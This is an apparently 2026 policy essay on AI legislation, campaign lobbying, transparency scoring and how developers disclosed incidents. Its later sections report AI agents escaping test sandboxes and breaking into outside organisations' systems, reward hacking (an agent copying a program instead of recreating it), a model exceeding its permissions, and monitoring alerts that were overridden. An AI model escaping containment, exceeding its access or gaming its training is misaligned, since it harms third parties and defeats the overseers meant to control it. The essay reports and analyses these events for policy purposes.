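Campaigners can brief legislators directly instead of waiting for public opinion to reach them. ControlAI, which warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, began briefing British members of parliament in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement. According to ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), the group wanted a visible sign that each politician understood the issue and cared about it. Politicians may hesitate to be the first to say that AI could kill everyone, but find it easier once trusted colleagues have said it.

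ControlAI (2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. The group also reports that in Canada and Germany, with one staff member in each country, it went from briefing about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in two months. In its *2025 Impact report*, it claims the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers and credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how supporters introduced the group to their colleagues, and how constituents used its email tool to contact their representatives.

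These figures are good evidence that ControlAI was active, but weak evidence of its influence. ControlAI collected them itself and uses them to argue that its work succeeds. Lawmakers who agreed to meet were probably more receptive to begin with, and some may already have been worried about AI. Supporting a statement also carries much less political risk than voting against one's party or an important local employer.

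*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation, compares ControlAI's recruitment of supporters with that of eight other UK campaigns. It judges further funding likely to be highly cost-effective for people who take extinction from AI seriously. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, shows that recruiting politicians can lead to a law. It persuaded 412 of the 646 MPs to sign a motion for a climate bill, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has had two debates and a proposed amendment to a government bill, but no law, and it has much less support in Parliament.

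ControlAI could test its influence with a randomized experiment, as Butler and Nickerson did. It could list the lawmakers it wants to brief, choose half of them at random to approach first, and compare what the two halves say and how they vote over the next few months. To keep the comparison fair, it would count lawmakers who declined a meeting as part of the half it approached.

Briefings and public disclosures probably reinforce each other. Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. According to an interview quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, after Coxon's resignation he met with one representative in Washington with the door open, and about six came in to ask urgent questions, such as how much time was left. Thezvi also reports that Greg Casar, who, with Sanders, wants to ban superintelligent AI, became convinced of the danger by reading Soares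 and Yudkowsky's book. Persuading one member of Congress may affect the law more than a small shift in a national poll. ControlAI already had supporters in place when the Hugging Face news broke, and was among the groups that endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Money on both sides

Companies can use a policy window too. On 9 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." OpenAI and other developers say publicly that they welcome oversight, but the Hindustan Times article, first published in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that they have at times privately warned against rules they consider too burdensome. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect of these warnings.

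Election spending is more visible. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wanted stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First at least $63 million, so the side that favoured regulation spent more.

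| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, with two races undecided | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the difference in win rates doesn't show that it was more persuasive. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed federal records and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

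The most expensive fight was over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. He lost in June even though his allies spent almost twice as much as his opponents. His defeat might lead state legislators to conclude that writing an AI law invites an expensive attack, but it also hurt the industry's campaign. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In November, Public First helped two other state legislators who had written AI bills win seats in the House, including Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

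Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Alex Jacquez, who works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. But the industry needs less influence than its opponents do, because one chamber or a presidential veto can stop a bill.

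The split between developers may matter more than the sums. Gilens and Page would expect a law to be more likely to pass when some powerful groups want it, and the state laws that passed were closer than SB 1047 to what leading developers could accept. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports Representative Sam Liccardo saying that disclosure and independent audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. If those become federal law first, public alarm may have led Congress to act when it did, with the companies deciding how far it went.

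### Where federal law stands

On 4 December 2026, Congress was still far from agreement and had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing further transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. The choice could matter as much as the rules themselves, because a weak federal law could undo stronger state protections, as the 1965 cigarette labelling law did.

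*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticised a three-year federal override of state AI rules at a debate in December because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small companies. Fiefia had withdrawn a bill on safety plans and whistleblowers earlier in the year and intends to bring it back.

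Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sets out the votes they need. Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI bill supported by every Democrat would also need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would require 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract majorities that large, but stricter rules probably would not.

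Some members of Congress are preparing for the next disclosure. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Moran and two Democrats. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and inform Congress's response. Lieu has risen to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, and in late November he still hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress began.

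A bill on federal permits that would also protect customers from the energy costs of data centres had got further. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It still needed a final vote.

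## Did disclosure change what AI developers do?

While Congress argued over bills, developers paused some training, tightened their monitoring and promised to give outsiders access. Publicity may not have caused these changes, because a company that finds its agents breaking into other people's computers has reasons to act even if nobody else hears about it.

### Scoring companies on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to change developers' behavior through publicity alone. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 items, giving a point for each one it adequately discloses. The items range from the sources of the company's training data to whether it lets outsiders test a model's risks before release. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they hoped to encourage developers to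 share more.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Material already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own searches for six |

The rise in 2024 was largely real. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found the biggest gains in information about data, labour and computing power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies had published something new on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Asking companies directly and telling them that their answers would be public seems to have increased disclosure within seven months.

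The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the items and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Without the four newcomers, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost 2 to 6 points, but they may not have become more secretive, since the test was stricter. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used in training.

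Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which fits the argument that expert customers make disclosure worthwhile.

The index measures how open companies are, not how well they behave, so a company could gain a point by publishing terrible test results. It also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December, so the scores can't show whether that summer's incidents made companies more open.

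### OpenAI before and after the attack became public

OpenAI knew well before the public that its agents could escape. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, staff noticed in late May that an agent in training had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software store, which went down. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents got out again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

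OpenAI reacted far more strongly after it linked its agents to the attack on 20 July. Within three days it reported shutting down work with the whole family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped training the main one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a wider pause on 18 August.

Publicity is only one possible reason for the difference. The July incident was also more serious than the June one, because the agents broke into another company's systems instead of damaging OpenAI's own. OpenAI also says that an alert from its own monitoring, not Hugging Face's announcement, prompted the investigation that uncovered the link. OpenAI would probably have stopped the tests even if Hugging Face had said nothing.

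Publicity better explains how much OpenAI disclosed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on the company on 24 July, and OpenAI promised a technical report the same day. The report included facts that outsiders could not have discovered. For example, an agent asked to recreate a program had found a way to copy the original instead, and training had rewarded it for doing so. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. OpenAI also admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

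Some later restrictions had a different cause. OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs for its Astra models paused until it could move them to more secure systems, because it had decided that the models might have critical hacking abilities. It might have kept the jobs paused for that reason even without the attack or the headlines.

### What Anthropic learned from a rival

In the clearest case of disclosure changing a developer's conduct, one developer responded to another's announcement. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began checking 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

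Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted this search. The earliest break-in was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, the break-ins might have stayed unknown to everyone, including Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of training. It also built a monitor that can block an escape attempt before it happens. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install such monitoring and strengthen its test environments. The incidents Anthropic had just found were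 the direct cause of these changes, but it had found them only because of a rival's public disclosure.

OpenAI's technical details were also useful in a way that opinion polls could not detect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree, which supports the company's view that fixing flawed training tasks reduces this danger.

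Other measures in the same post began before this publicity. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating for rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of an effort that began that month. Axios mentions the engineers alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, which could lead readers to credit disclosure with a decision made months earlier.

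Google offers a rough comparison because its incidents stayed private for longer. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in which Claude and Gemini broke into real systems. It told Complex that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July and fixed the known problems weeks before the news broke (*Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*). Google's head of security engineering said Google had worked with Irregular to change the tests. A developer can therefore fix a flawed test without public pressure. But Google's incidents seem to have been milder than OpenAI's, and Google already knew how much attention the other companies had received.

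### Promises that a company can withdraw

Three further changes in September 2026 look more like responses to publicity, at least in part. Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators can help a company convince people who no longer take its word, though it could repair a test environment without them. Anthropic had already been arranging a review by METR, the independent group that studied the Hugging Face attack, so its promise extended an existing effort.

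OpenAI's call that month for mandatory national rules was also aimed at people outside the company. The attack had given OpenAI a new argument for regulation, but the company had also said it meant to use the opportunity to shape policy.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is different, because the reported reason was a result from OpenAI's internal tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Private test results can therefore stop a release. Publicity may have made the decision easier, since another escape after that summer would have harmed OpenAI far more than the first.

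Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, publicly committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic made the change even though anyone could compare the two versions, and journalists did, so competition evidently mattered more to it than embarrassment.

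The same revision added regular public reports on risk, so Anthropic began to disclose more while committing to less. Its published promises were a poor guide to its behaviour, because it weakened some of them and also took steps that no pledge required, freezing its training tasks in April and pausing some training that summer.

### How long the companies waited

If admitting to incidents harms developers, they will learn not to disclose them. The table shows how quickly the main incidents of 2026 became public.

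| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, before it knew whose agents they were |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
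| Meta's model breaks into an outside organisation | Unclear | Probably late July | By September | Meta |
| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By August | August | September | OpenAI, which told the government on 10 September |

The date when Meta knew is inferred from Irregular's statement, because Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* also links Irregular to Meta's incident.

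OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach one day after finding the link. It had little choice by then. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI was slower when no victim had come forward first. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal incident, and then wrote to an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

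Anthropic is the only developer in the table that clearly found its own incidents and published them within days. But early disclosures can be less accurate. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it described two alignment problems, one of them recklessness. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of "misalignment of this severity". The first account was too favorable to the model, but Anthropic corrected it publicly, as OpenAI could have done in Australia.

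Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's reasons for not disclosing the incidents. Google did not consider them misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it detected that it had entered real services, and thought public disclosure was unnecessary because they had caused no harm. One of Anthropic's three models had also stopped by itself, but Anthropic published that incident anyway. The two companies made opposite decisions about similar incidents, and neither had to explain its choice until a newspaper asked.

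### Does candour cost a company anything?

Regulators have given developers some reason to fear disclosure. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The Russian outlet RBC's *Еврокомиссия готовит расследования против OpenAI и Anthropic*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials were preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies had reported their incidents. Anthropic might reasonably wonder what it gained by looking for incidents. But officials would be neglecting their job if they ignored a break-in because the company responsible had reported it, and in OpenAI's case they wanted fuller disclosure.

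Hugging Face was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

No study appears to have measured whether customers or investors left a developer because of these disclosures. Customers had little immediate reason to leave OpenAI, since it reported that the attack had not affected their data. Researchers could apply the method Hamilton used to study polluters' share prices to the news about Google and Meta, but they would probably struggle to find an effect, because one test incident is minor compared with everything else that moves the share prices of such large companies.

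Hospitals provide better evidence that admitting mistakes can do an organisation little harm. The University of Michigan's health system began to admit medical errors to patients and offer compensation, instead of waiting for them to sue. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits also fell. The study had no control group, so part of the decline may have come from other changes in Michigan. The health system also offered compensation along with its admissions, so the public may respond less favourably to a developer that publishes an incident report without compensating anyone.

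For a company that considers only its own costs, silence is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* < *C*,

where *p* is the chance that someone else exposes the incident, *L* is what exposure would cost and *C* is the cost of reporting it. Suppose reporting would cost $10 million and exposure $30 million. Silence is then cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. Google's two months of silence would make sense on these terms if it thought a leak unlikely. Laws can change the calculation by making concealment more expensive, making exposure more likely, or making an honest report less costly.

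### What legal duties change

Existing laws do little to deter concealment. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, Illinois will have the same 72-hour limit as New York. But Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met these states' definition of a reportable incident. The EU's definition may also exclude the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

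Even where a duty applies, the penalty can be small. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the invented example, adding the maximum fine to the cost of exposure would lower the chance of exposure at which honesty becomes worthwhile from 33% to only 32%. American computer crime law adds little, because it requires that someone intentionally accessed a system, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

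Another weakness of deadlines is that they usually start when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and if Anthropic had never searched its records, no deadline would have started. Requiring companies to search their test records regularly would remove this advantage of not looking.

### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation regulators chose to make honest reporting less risky for the people who do it. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early and their airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

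The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others describe a mistake or hazard to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes reports. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in well over a million reports.

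Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, instruments and training also contributed, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved. The number of reports can't show how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are mainly useful for revealing hazards that others can then avoid, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement.

A system for reporting AI near misses without blame could have helped in June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand at the time that agents were passing messages to one another, although some staff had seen it happen. If an engineer could have reported this without being blamed, to a body that warned every developer, Irregular's clients might have known before July.

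The aviation system mainly protects individuals, and extending the same leniency to companies is riskier. The regulator also lets airlines avoid fines if they promptly report and fix their own violations. In 2007 Southwest Airlines admitted that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but kept flying some of them uninspected. The public learned of this in 2008, after two of the regulator's inspectors took their concerns to Congress.

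Leniency has worked better in environmental regulation. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that American companies that reported their own environmental violations later complied better with the law. Regulators also inspected them less. These companies may already have been trying to improve, but regulators would still have been right to spend more of their time on the others.

### Whistleblowers

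Concealed incidents are more likely to come out when employees can speak safely. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. This is a clearer case of publicity changing a developer's conduct than anything from 2026, because OpenAI had written the terms itself and the only thing that changed that week was that the public learned about them.

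Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a company may break no law when it trains a deceptive model or ignores an alert. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by forbidding developers to punish safety staff who report a serious catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The law protects only employees whose jobs involve managing such risks, and it doesn't protect them for telling a journalist. An engineer on another team who disagreed with the decision on 27 June to let the test continue might not have been covered, and would have had to decide alone whether a few agents probing an internal network counted as a catastrophic danger.
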